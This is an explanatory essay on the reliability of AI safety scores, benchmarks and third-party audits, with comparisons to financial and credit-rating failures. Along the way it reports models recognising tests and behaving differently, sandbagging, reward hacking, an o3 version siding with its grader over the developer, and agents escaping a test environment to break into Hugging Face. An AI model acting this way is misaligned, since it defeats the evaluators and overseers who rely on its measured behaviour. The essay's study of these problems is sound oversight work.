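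Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 100 out of 1,000 requests and the automated judge misses 20 of them. The evaluator would report a failure rate of 8% instead of 10%. Anyone who reran the test with the same judge would get about 8% again, and adding more requests would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. To find the error, someone would have to compare the judge's decisions with human ones.

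The test may also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would do well on a test of refusal rates, but a person in distress may need sympathy and directions to help. Most tests also use single requests, whereas a user can rephrase a request or reveal its purpose gradually. If a model had a 2% chance of failing at each turn, independently of the others, it would fail at least once in about a third of 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.98²⁰). A published failure rate of 2%, though accurate for single requests, would therefore greatly understate how often the model fails in long conversations.

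### Evidence chosen by the companies

Most of the public evidence about AI companies comes from the companies themselves, and the Future of Life Institute has to take their official reports as true. Its staff also preferred companies' own documents to second-hand reports wherever possible. This is normal good practice and avoids intermediaries' errors, but it gives the companies more control over the evidence. Investigative journalists supplied some of the information the companies had left out.

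McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier cases from other industries in which companies misled the public about safety. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. A safety score for Vioxx based on Merck's public statements could have been fully open, with published weights, quotations and reasons, and still been far too favourable.

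Disclosure is better at exposing broken promises than hidden dangers. Critics could spot xAI's missing model card for Grok 4 because both the promise and its breach were public. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of companies' frameworks and found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Companies don't publish logs that explain their revisions, so outsiders often can't tell whether there was a good reason for such a change. Only someone with access to a company can check whether it keeps promises about its internal practices.

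### Leaked, gamed and recognised tests

Publishing a test helps outsiders find its faults, but the questions can then enter models' training data, as the GSM8K mathematics problems probably did. Developers can include test questions unintentionally, because they collect huge amounts of text from the internet. A model trained on a safety test's questions may learn to refuse the published harmful requests but not the same requests in different words.

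Readers usually can't rule out overlap between a model's training data and the tests used to evaluate it. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately measures and discloses this overlap. The problem also affects company scores that include benchmark results, such as those in the AI Safety Index.

Developers can also deliberately train a model to pass a test, and a model can find a shortcut on its own. Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that models may pass without the intended behaviour if the questions are predictable, the answers are accessible in the test environment or the grader rewards superficial compliance. For example, a grader that looks for warnings encourages a model to add them.

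A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Stelling and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems will conceal dangerous capabilities, which researchers call "sandbagging". Let f be the model's failure rate when it takes a request to be real, and q the share of test requests that it recognises as tests. If it never fails when it recognises a test, then

measured failure rate = (1 − q) × f.

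With f = 5% and q = 90%, the test would show a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in real use. Rerunning it would give the same result, because the model would recognise the test again.

A low failure rate alone can't show whether a model is safe or has recognised the test, since both would produce the same score. Evaluators could make the test more realistic and see whether the failure rate rises, or compare the results with records of real use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that tests resemble real use as far as is practical, so that results apply outside the test. Realistic requests should also be harder for a model to recognise as tests.

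### Held-out tests and their cost

The usual defence against leaked test questions is to keep some or all of them secret. NIST has started a programme, AITE, that tests models on data they could not have seen in advance, beginning with models that process both images and text. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* links the launch to demand for independent testing, which grew after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's platform.

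An evaluator can also use secret questions to detect leaks. Suppose a benchmark has 1,200 questions, and the evaluator publishes 1,000 and keeps a random 200 secret. If a model gets 95% of the public questions right but only 85% of the secret ones, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 secret questions, the standard error would be about 8 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

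Withholding more questions makes leaks easier to detect but leaves outsiders fewer to examine. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada argues that evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce the risk substantially, because developers can use the released ones to generate similar questions for training. It adds that evaluators are still debating how much to withhold.

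If a test is fully secret, readers have only a description of the method. They can't check the answer key for errors or see whether the questions favour one developer's style. The Canadian department suggests that evaluators who withhold dangerous material should explain how they created and checked the questions, and perhaps publish invented examples. Under STREAM, a developer can give sensitive details to an independent body and include that body's statement in its report, but readers then have to trust that body. An evaluator could also publish old questions after replacing them. Outsiders could then check past results, but only after people had used those results.

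Test questions also become harder to keep secret once they are used. When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's service, as Artificial Analysis does with proprietary models, the questions pass through the developer's computers. An evaluator who wants to reuse them has to rely on the developer not to keep them or train on them.

Fresh questions do not prevent every kind of gaming either. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) is a study of Chatbot Arena, where users ask their own questions and compare models' answers, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak. McCaslin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, and warn that similar problems could arise in safety testing.

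Choosing the best result from several variants of a model raises the reported score even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose a developer submits ten variants to a secret test of 100 questions, and each would get 83% right in the long run. If their results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 89% on average. A developer that reports only this result gains about 6 points by luck, even though nobody saw the questions in advance. The evaluator could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or publishing every result.

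Secret criteria would be a poor solution for company scores, because companies could not tell what to improve and nobody could have raised an objection like EleutherAI's. But openness has a drawback here too, since companies can also learn from SaferAI's suggestions what to write to get a higher mark. A scorer could publish its criteria without announcing which of a company's promises it will compare with the company's conduct in a given year, so that the company would have to keep its promises to prepare for the check.

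## What an independent audit can and cannot establish

To compare a company's promises with its conduct, a scorer has to see the company's internal records or rely on someone who has. An independent auditor can examine the company to check whether its claims are true. An auditor can also examine the scorer to check whether its staff followed the published method and whether the results are stable. People often confuse these two audits, but the result of one is not evidence about the other. Auditors could confirm every sentence of a company's safety framework without discovering that the scorer had entered a mark of 15% as 51%, and a score whose every mark and sum had been confirmed could still rely on lies the company told about its tests.

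### Audit, evaluation and assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation, verification and audit for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026. An evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. An audit of an AI developer combines the two and requires deep access to non-public information. Running a public benchmark on a public model is therefore an evaluation but not an audit, even if an outsider does it.

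Brundage and colleagues use "assurance" to mean how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use it to mean constructive reviews throughout a system's life, and associate audits with checking compliance after the fact. They borrow this meaning from business accounting, where an audit checks a company's statements against its records and assurance also examines the processes that produce the records.

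Word choice can affect what a company has to do. Leading AI companies signed a document at the White House that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A company could keep that pledge by having an outsider run a few tests on one model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three purposes of third-party assessment: confirming a company's claims, adding an independent method and supplying expertise that the company lacks. Only the first makes an assessment an audit. A biologist who helps a company design a better test improves the evidence but does not check what the company reports about the results.

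### Access and the conclusions it supports

An evaluator with "black-box" access can send requests to a model and read the answers, but cannot look inside it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research concluding that such access is not enough for many rigorous audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which link the depth of access to what auditors can conclude.

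| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with and without safety filters; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
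| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; decision records; incident history; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, records and decisions; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
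| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for all leading developers. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 cost several million dollars a year.

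An assurance level describes how thoroughly auditors looked, not how safe they found a company to be. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A scorer who gave companies more points for a higher level would reward that company despite the finding.

At AAL-2, auditors examine samples of a company's work, which limits what they can conclude. Suppose they check 60 randomly chosen safety decisions and find no rule violations. If staff broke the rules in 5% of all decisions, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The auditors can therefore be about 95% confident that staff broke the rules in less than 5% of decisions. But this holds only if the sample comes from a complete list, and a company could hide a decision by leaving it off.

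Auditors can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from an accurate assessment of one system. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". A developer usually runs many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. A clean report on the public chatbot may therefore be little evidence about the company's most dangerous system. The public product can also change after the audit if staff connect a new tool or relax a filter. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

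Access to a finished model may not be enough to judge how it came to behave well. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues that bad tendencies may appear during training and then disappear from view before release. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes three kinds of access that Apollo proposes. Auditors can use intermediate versions of a model to see whether its behaviour changed during training. They can use the training data and records of what the model did in training to see whether training rewarded bad behaviour. They can use records of the developer's decisions to see how staff responded to warning signs. Apollo compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario, a late version sided with the grader over the developer's wishes 87% of the time, against 40% for an earlier version. An auditor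 with access to only the late version would not know that the rate had risen.

Giving evaluators deep access creates security risks for the developer, and precautions against those risks can weaken the audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests measures such as company-managed devices, escorted access and activity logs. It also warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine the evaluators' independence.

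A pilot that AVERI reported in August 2026 shows how technology can reduce this conflict. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on secret questions from MLCommons' safety tests, using a protected computer that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. Normally, a developer can see an evaluator's secret questions. According to MINT Research, Google still controlled part of the proof, because its own services signed the report certifying that the computer was running the agreed code. AVERI also had to accept some proprietary code that nobody outside Google could inspect. The pilot demonstrated a method of access, but the public learned nothing from it about the model's safety because AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence.

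### Working conditions for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, helped write the standard and describes five conditions.

1. Evaluators have enough access and resources, and state publicly if they did not.
2. They minimise and disclose conflicts of interest, including who paid for the work.
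3. They choose their own methods and control the analysis and the written report.
4. They publish enough detail for readers to interpret the results.
5. They withhold dangerous or confidential material, but not to hide unfavourable findings.

SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training. It lets developers read its reports before publication to point out confidential business information, but it does not let them remove results for looking bad.

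Evaluators who adopt AEF-1 may still not get these conditions. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment as a result. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

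Disclosing that the evaluators had four days makes SecureBio's evaluation more useful. Readers can treat a failure to find a dangerous capability in that time as weaker evidence that the capability is absent than the same result after a month. A score that only records whether outside testing took place would be the same for both evaluations.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do without human help, has published some of the most detailed outside reviews of a company's safety claims. Anthropic argues in its reports that particular risks from its models are low, and METR examines the argument and the evidence.

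METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. "Sabotage" here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without its redactions, so the reviewers could see the material withheld from the public.

METR (2026) then reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR says that during the full review, Anthropic also shared a draft of an internal team's criticism of the report and answered more than two dozen questions. The reviewers judged the redactions by their scope, Anthropic's stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material was important.

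METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the alignment assessment, a set of tests for whether the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers thought the model might have recognised that it was being tested. They also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. They said that several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments, and recommended investigating more deeply whether the model recognises tests and hides its reasoning.

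The auditors still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. They were more confident in this because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anyone could have known that without confidential access, and it is more reassuring about common failures than about rare ones or misbehaviour nobody would notice.

METR (2026) was harsher in its review of another part of Anthropic's case, the section of the February 2026 risk report on models automating research and development. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model. The reviewers thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people are poor at answering such questions accurately. They also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence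 alone, they would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but they accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

A scorer who checked only whether each report had outside review would give Anthropic the same credit for both, although METR found that one of them did not adequately support its conclusion. A scorer who recorded only that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions would also miss this weakness.

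The reviews led to revisions. Anthropic sent METR a new version of the sabotage report on 3 March, and METR expected the public version to change accordingly. METR also wrote an updated review of the research section to cover the changes it expected there. In the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers still do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion. METR published its reviews of the original versions as well, so readers can see what Anthropic originally claimed.

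These reviews fall between peer review and audit. The reviewers had confidential evidence, but they examined Anthropic's case rather than building their own, and they covered only the risks in the documents before them. Anthropic's next risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap affected Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks. Someone reviewing only the section on automated research would have had no reason to find the gap. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so, as Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

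The agreed scope of an audit can exclude the most important question. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research reports that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' actions in detail but couldn't explain what had made the agents likely to act that way.

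METR has gained some independence in publishing. Some earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports for approval, but in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-level report. METR nevertheless says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### How far test results carry over to real use

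Better access helps auditors test a model, but the results may not predict what happens when people use it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She expects evaluation to get harder as researchers move from single models to systems and then to groups of agents, because each step adds things that can change the result.

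Auditing is harder when models can recognise tests. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. If he is right, an auditor with complete access to the test records could confirm every result without learning how the model behaves outside the tests.

Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that the results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on tasks, they are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal. That is useful, but it does not show how often the models will cheat in an office or a hospital.

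Some evaluations do not measure risk. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that attendees at a discussion among evaluators gave model performance on public benchmarks as an example. An auditor who confirmed a benchmark result would establish something about the model's capability, but not how much risk it poses.

### Statistical audits of scorers

Organizations that score countries have much more experience with outside audits than those that score AI companies. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which helped write the OECD's handbook on composite indicators, audits international indices. Its auditors check whether the indicators fit together statistically and how much the ranks depend on the designer's choices.

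One of these audits covered the *Global Innovation Index 2020*, published by Cornell University, the business school INSEAD and the World Intellectual Property Organization. The index ranked 131 economies on 80 indicators in seven groups. Five groups measured inputs to innovation, such as education, and two measured outputs, such as patents. Each economy's overall score was the average of its input score and its output score, so each input group had 10% of the weight and each output group had 25%.

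The auditors drew 1,000 sets of weights at random. Each input group could have between 10% and 30% of the input score, and each output group between 40% and 60% of the output score. They combined every set with two ways of treating missing data and two kinds of average, which gave

1,000 × 2 × 2 = 4,000

recalculations. For each economy, they reported the range that contained 90% of its simulated ranks. The published ranks of most economies were close to the middle of their simulated ranks, and the auditors considered the index reliable on the whole.

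The auditors tested only the choices they varied. They kept inputs and outputs equally important, so they did not show how a country's rank would change if outputs counted twice as much as inputs. In 2012, they had also agreed with the index's designers to halve some weights so that its parts would have a more balanced influence on the total. This was probably an improvement, but it meant that the auditors were later checking weights they had helped to choose.

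An auditor could easily apply the same approach to the SaferAI study. Suppose the raw weight for each of the four headings is drawn at random from between 15% and 35%, and the weights are then scaled to add up to 100%. With the published marks, Anthropic would rank above OpenAI in about 83% of draws using an ordinary average, but in only about 25% using a geometric mean. If both kinds of average were equally likely, Anthropic would rank above OpenAI in about 54% of draws. The auditor would have to report that first place was undecided, even though every published sum was correct.

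### Doing Business

A statistical auditor normally starts from the scorer's data, so the audit will not reveal whether someone changed the data beforehand. This happened to the World Bank's *Doing Business* index, which ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a business.

The index had strong academic credentials. Djankov, La Porta and colleagues had developed the approach in *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading peer-reviewed journal. The paper counted the procedures, time and cost needed to start a company in 85 countries. The Bank launched *Doing Business* the following year and later added an overall ranking. It published both the method and the scores. By the 2018 edition, the overall score was a simple average across ten topics.

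Critics could therefore test some of the Bank's decisions. In 2018, Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a research institute, recalculated the ranking with a constant set of indicators and found that changes in method explained much of Chile's movement over the years. In 2013, a panel led by South Africa's former finance minister Trevor Manuel had advised the Bank to drop the overall ranking, but the Bank kept it.

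In June 2020, people inside the World Bank, not disclosure, exposed the altered data in its Doing Business index by reporting irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank suspended the index in August and reviewed changes that staff had made to the data for the last five editions after the normal checks. In December, it published corrections for four countries.

| Country and edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
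|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed staff and examined internal documents. It reported in September 2021 that the team preparing the 2018 edition had expected China to fall from 78th to 85th. After pressure from senior management, the team changed China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. This raised China's total score by nearly one point, to 65.3, and kept it in 78th place. The total is the average of ten equally weighted topic scores, so raising it by one point requires adding ten points across the topics.

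According to the lawyers, the pressure came from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and her adviser Simeon Djankov, a co-author of the 2002 paper. Georgieva denied wrongdoing. By the time of the report she headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board reaffirmed its confidence in her after its own review. The lawyers also reported that changes for the 2020 edition had let Saudi Arabia replace Jordan as the country that had improved most. The Bank ended *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021.

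The peer-reviewed paper and the public method could not have revealed what happened, because the published data already contained the altered figures. Anyone who recalculated China's rank from that data would have got 78th place. The investigators needed earlier versions of the data, internal messages and staff who were willing to talk. An auditor of an AI scorer would need similar material, starting with a record of every change to a mark after the first rating, showing who made it and why. Even small changes would be worth checking, since a few hundredths of a point can decide a letter grade in the AI Safety Index.

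### No comparable audit of an AI risk score

Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of an AI risk score. EleutherAI's criticism of the Foundation Model Transparency Index came closest, but the critics had no access to the index team's internal records. METR's reviews and AVERI's pilot examined a developer's claims and a developer's model rather than a scorer's work.

An auditor could do useful work on the AI Safety Index without asking any company for access. If the Future of Life Institute showed the auditor its reviewers' confidential grades, the auditor could report how well the reviewers agreed. The auditor could also recalculate the nine totals from the unrounded grades, check that the institute used the same closing date for all companies, and look for changes made after someone had seen the ranking.

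The main thing missing from the SaferAI study is a record of how the marks changed before publication. If the raters kept their original marks, an auditor could see how much they first disagreed. For an automated score such as Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, an auditor could rerun a sample of the tests and compare the automated grader's decisions with human ones.

### The comparison with financial audit

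Supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors under carefully controlled terms, so confidentiality need not rule out an AI audit. They would also adopt the rule that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would reduce AI companies' incentive to withhold their worst evidence.

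The comparison with financial auditing is weaker where financial auditors rely on detailed standards. Accounting rules specify when a sale counts as revenue, so two auditors can usually test the same entry in the same way. EY (2025), an accounting firm with a commercial interest in the subject, lists ambiguous terms, poorly defined subjects and insufficiently defined criteria among the obstacles to AI assessments. An auditor can confirm that SaferAI's raters used their checklist. But if one rater thinks a policy "partially" addresses a criterion and another thinks it does so "moderately", the auditor has no similar rule for deciding which of them is right.

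Financial auditors can also check many figures against outside records. If a company says it has $10 million in a bank account, the bank can confirm the balance. Nobody can confirm a 0.2% chance of catastrophe in this way. Auditors can best verify AI claims that can be checked against records, such as the date of a test or the number of times staff overrode a safety rule.

AI systems change often and can give different answers to the same request, unlike a balance sheet, whose figures for a given date stay the same. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, warns that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Because of such changes, Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. Any company score that cited the audit would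 then need to lapse too.

Financial audits can fail even with settled standards and checkable figures. In 2020, the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of the cash it had reported probably did not exist, although its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for years. Auditors of AI companies would have less settled rules and fewer outside records to help them detect concealment.

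Even a perfect financial audit can establish only that the accounts fairly represent the company's finances under the accounting rules. The company may still be a risky investment. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that an AI company followed its safety framework without showing that the framework reduces risk. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own method. They tried it on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the method was usable and could identify problems, but they did not try to show that better processes cause better outcomes.

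Audits can also have little effect because their criteria are too narrow. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law's scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do. An employer could pass every required check even if its tool caused harm that the audit did not cover.

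A safety framework can have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues gave one company 25% on whether outsiders will replicate its evaluations. The company promises to work with outsiders on testing its safeguards if it decides that a deployment warrants this and good testing is available. If it always decided that no outside test was warranted, an auditor could confirm that it had kept its promise, and SaferAI's auditor could confirm that the raters had followed their checklist, even though nobody outside the company had tested the safeguards.

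## Who pays, appoints and corrects the scorer

A company that can refuse an outside test can influence what the public learns about it without falsifying anything. People who pay a scorer, choose its reviewers or write its criteria can likewise influence its scores. A scorer is independent to the extent that people with a stake in the result have no such influence. It can be independent in some ways but not others. For example, it may refuse money from AI companies but let them help write the criteria.

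### The parts of independence

| Part | How it could bias a score | Evidence that would reveal the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Money: who pays for the work | The scorer goes easy on its funders | An outside rater with the same evidence gives lower marks to funders but not to other companies |
| Appointment: who chooses the scorer or its reviewers | Companies hire whoever is most lenient | A company's score rises when it changes scorer, though its practices stay the same |
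| Publication: who can delay, edit or block a result | Bad results stay private | A register of every assessment started shows that some results never appeared |
| Authorship: who writes the standard | The criteria reward what their authors already do or sell | The authors' products or clients drop in rank under criteria that other people wrote |
| Advocacy: which policies the scorer campaigns for | The scorer rewards allies, or grades the whole industry harshly to support its campaign | Companies with similar practices but different political positions get different marks |

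A conflict of interest is a reason to look for bias, but it is not proof of bias. A scorer may mark its funders fairly, and the absence of conflicts does not guarantee careful scoring.

Companies can also pay in kind. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in API credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI, the company under investigation, gave METR the credits, which paid for the use of a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, $400,000 could pay for an entire limited audit. An organisation smaller than METR might hesitate to upset a company whose help it needs for its next investigation, but the gift does not show that METR itself was lenient.

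Whoever appoints the scorers and decides which scores to publish can bias the published score even if every scorer is honest. Suppose an accurate score for a company would be 50%, and the company commissions three scorers whose errors are independent with a standard deviation of 8 points. If it publishes only the highest of the three scores, it will report about 57% on average. No scorer has favoured the company, so an auditor who examined the chosen scorer's work would find nothing wrong.

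Advocacy is harder to avoid, because people who know enough about AI risk to score it usually have opinions about policy. The Future of Life Institute, for example, gives companies credit for endorsing the superintelligence statement that it organised. Excluding every scorer who advocates a policy would exclude many of the best informed. Scorers could instead publish their rankings with and without the indicators that reflect the policies they advocate.

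### Five scorers with possible conflicts

Tumeryk sells AI security and scoring software. In June, Tumeryk (2026) announced that its chief executive had co-written the concept paper for the second version of RiskRubric, the Cloud Security Alliance's scoring system, and that the company had played a key role in developing the scoring model. The alliance also made Tumeryk an official scoring provider. Tumeryk launched a trial version of an assessment service for businesses, technology vendors, regulators and AI developers, so its customers may include companies whose own systems it scores.

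The standard might give extra weight to whatever Tumeryk's software can already test. The new Excessive Agency pillar is very weak evidence of this bias. The company's scanner does test whether agents overstep their limits, but a sensible standard for agents would include that anyway. The alliance wants several scanners to contribute to RiskRubric scores, which allows a better test. If Tumeryk scored its own customers higher than the other scanners did, but agreed with them about everyone else, readers would have good reason to worry.

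Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index alongside a taxonomy of risks from AI models, which it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft. Another 24 organisations supported the work, including model builders such as AI21 and Naver, security vendors such as CrowdStrike, and Gray Swan, which is itself a scorer. The first version of the index covers the harms that industry partners said concerned them most. The taxonomy leaves others for later, including model theft and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

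Companies that deploy models know a lot about how those models fail, and Artificial Analysis has a reasonable argument for starting with harms that nearly everyone condemns. But a partner could also steer the list away from harms that its own models handle badly. Someone outside the industry could check for this by writing a different list of harms, testing the same models on it, and seeing whether scores drop more for the partners' models than for the rest. It would also help to know who proposed each harm and whether any partner could veto one.

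Gray Swan's tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and the company developed 12 new safety benchmarks with NVIDIA, according to iAfrica's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. An NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, had the worst result on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers succeeded against it 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for the best model. NVIDIA's open-weight models were also among the worst for reward hacking, or cheating to score well on a task.

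These results are good evidence that Gray Swan does not simply give its partner, NVIDIA, good scores, but weaker evidence that NVIDIA had no influence on which hazards the benchmarks include, because a company can do badly on a test it helped make easier. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. If so, it shares authorship with NVIDIA but not funding or control over publication. A reader could look for bias by comparing NVIDIA's rank on the joint benchmarks with its rank on the others.

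SaferAI helped G42 write its safety framework and later ranked it third of twelve, three points ahead of Meta. If SaferAI scored about eight criteria of average weight 25 points too high, that would account for the lead. SaferAI published 65 marks for G42, so anyone can look for ones that are too high.

G42 could have had an advantage even if every mark was fair, because people who knew what SaferAI rewards helped write its framework. A second rater using the same criteria would not detect this. Stelling and colleagues mention another rubric, by Alaga and colleagues, that grades seven criteria from A to F. If G42 ranked much lower under that rubric, its third place might be partly due to familiarity with SaferAI's criteria. If it still ranked near the top, SaferAI's help probably just made the framework better.

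AIQA Global rates how well businesses govern their use of AI, using 250 data points. Its *Six Principles Define What Makes AI Governance Assurance Worthy of Public Trust* (2026), published in May, proposes that assurance should be independent, measurable, auditable, comparable, continuously updated and accountable. AIQA's chairman says the principles are not meant to protect it from competitors. The principles are sensible, but a rating firm has an obvious interest in principles it can meet.

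AIQA may have trouble meeting its own principle of independence, which requires freedom from "commercial or governance entanglement" with the organisations a firm evaluates. According to the announcement, AIQA's first commercial client is the law firm Vedder. If Vedder pays for a rating of itself, AIQA needs to explain why that is not commercial entanglement. The principles also call for independent oversight of a provider's methodology. AIQA could therefore answer doubts about authorship by letting an outsider judge it against all six principles and publish the result.

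### When borrowers pay for their own ratings

Credit ratings provide the best evidence on what happens when the rated party pays. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate those bonds, but before about 1970 investors paid. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged only investors for corporate ratings until 1974.

In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those with higher expected fees or weaker credit. If they had risen because paying issuers gave S&P better information, other bonds should have been affected as well.

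Competition between rating agencies did not solve the problem. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings of Moody's and S&P rose and became less informative about which companies would default. A company with more agencies to choose from can more easily hire a different one.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage securities paid for their ratings and could shop for the one they wanted. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Payment by sellers was only one cause of the inflated ratings. The agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country, a mistake that an agency free of conflicts could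 have made too.

This evidence applies most directly to commercial AI scorers and to auditors whom developers hire. It applies less to the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies itself and gave nearly all of them low grades. But AI scorers risk less than credit rating agencies do when they inflate a score, because no wave of defaults will expose them.

### Europe's rules for sustainability raters

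In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2024/3005 has applied to ESG raters since July 2026. It requires them to get authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, manage conflicts of interest and disclose their methods. It also bars them from selling consulting services to companies or investors. However, public authorities may not interfere with the methods raters choose.

ESG raters disagree mainly about how to measure the same things, so regulators would have had to settle many open questions to impose one method. Regulating conflicts of interest instead of methods would also suit AI risk scores, because a regulator can tell whether a scorer sells advice to a company it rates without knowing how much weight governance should get. However, these rules would not guarantee that the scores are meaningful.

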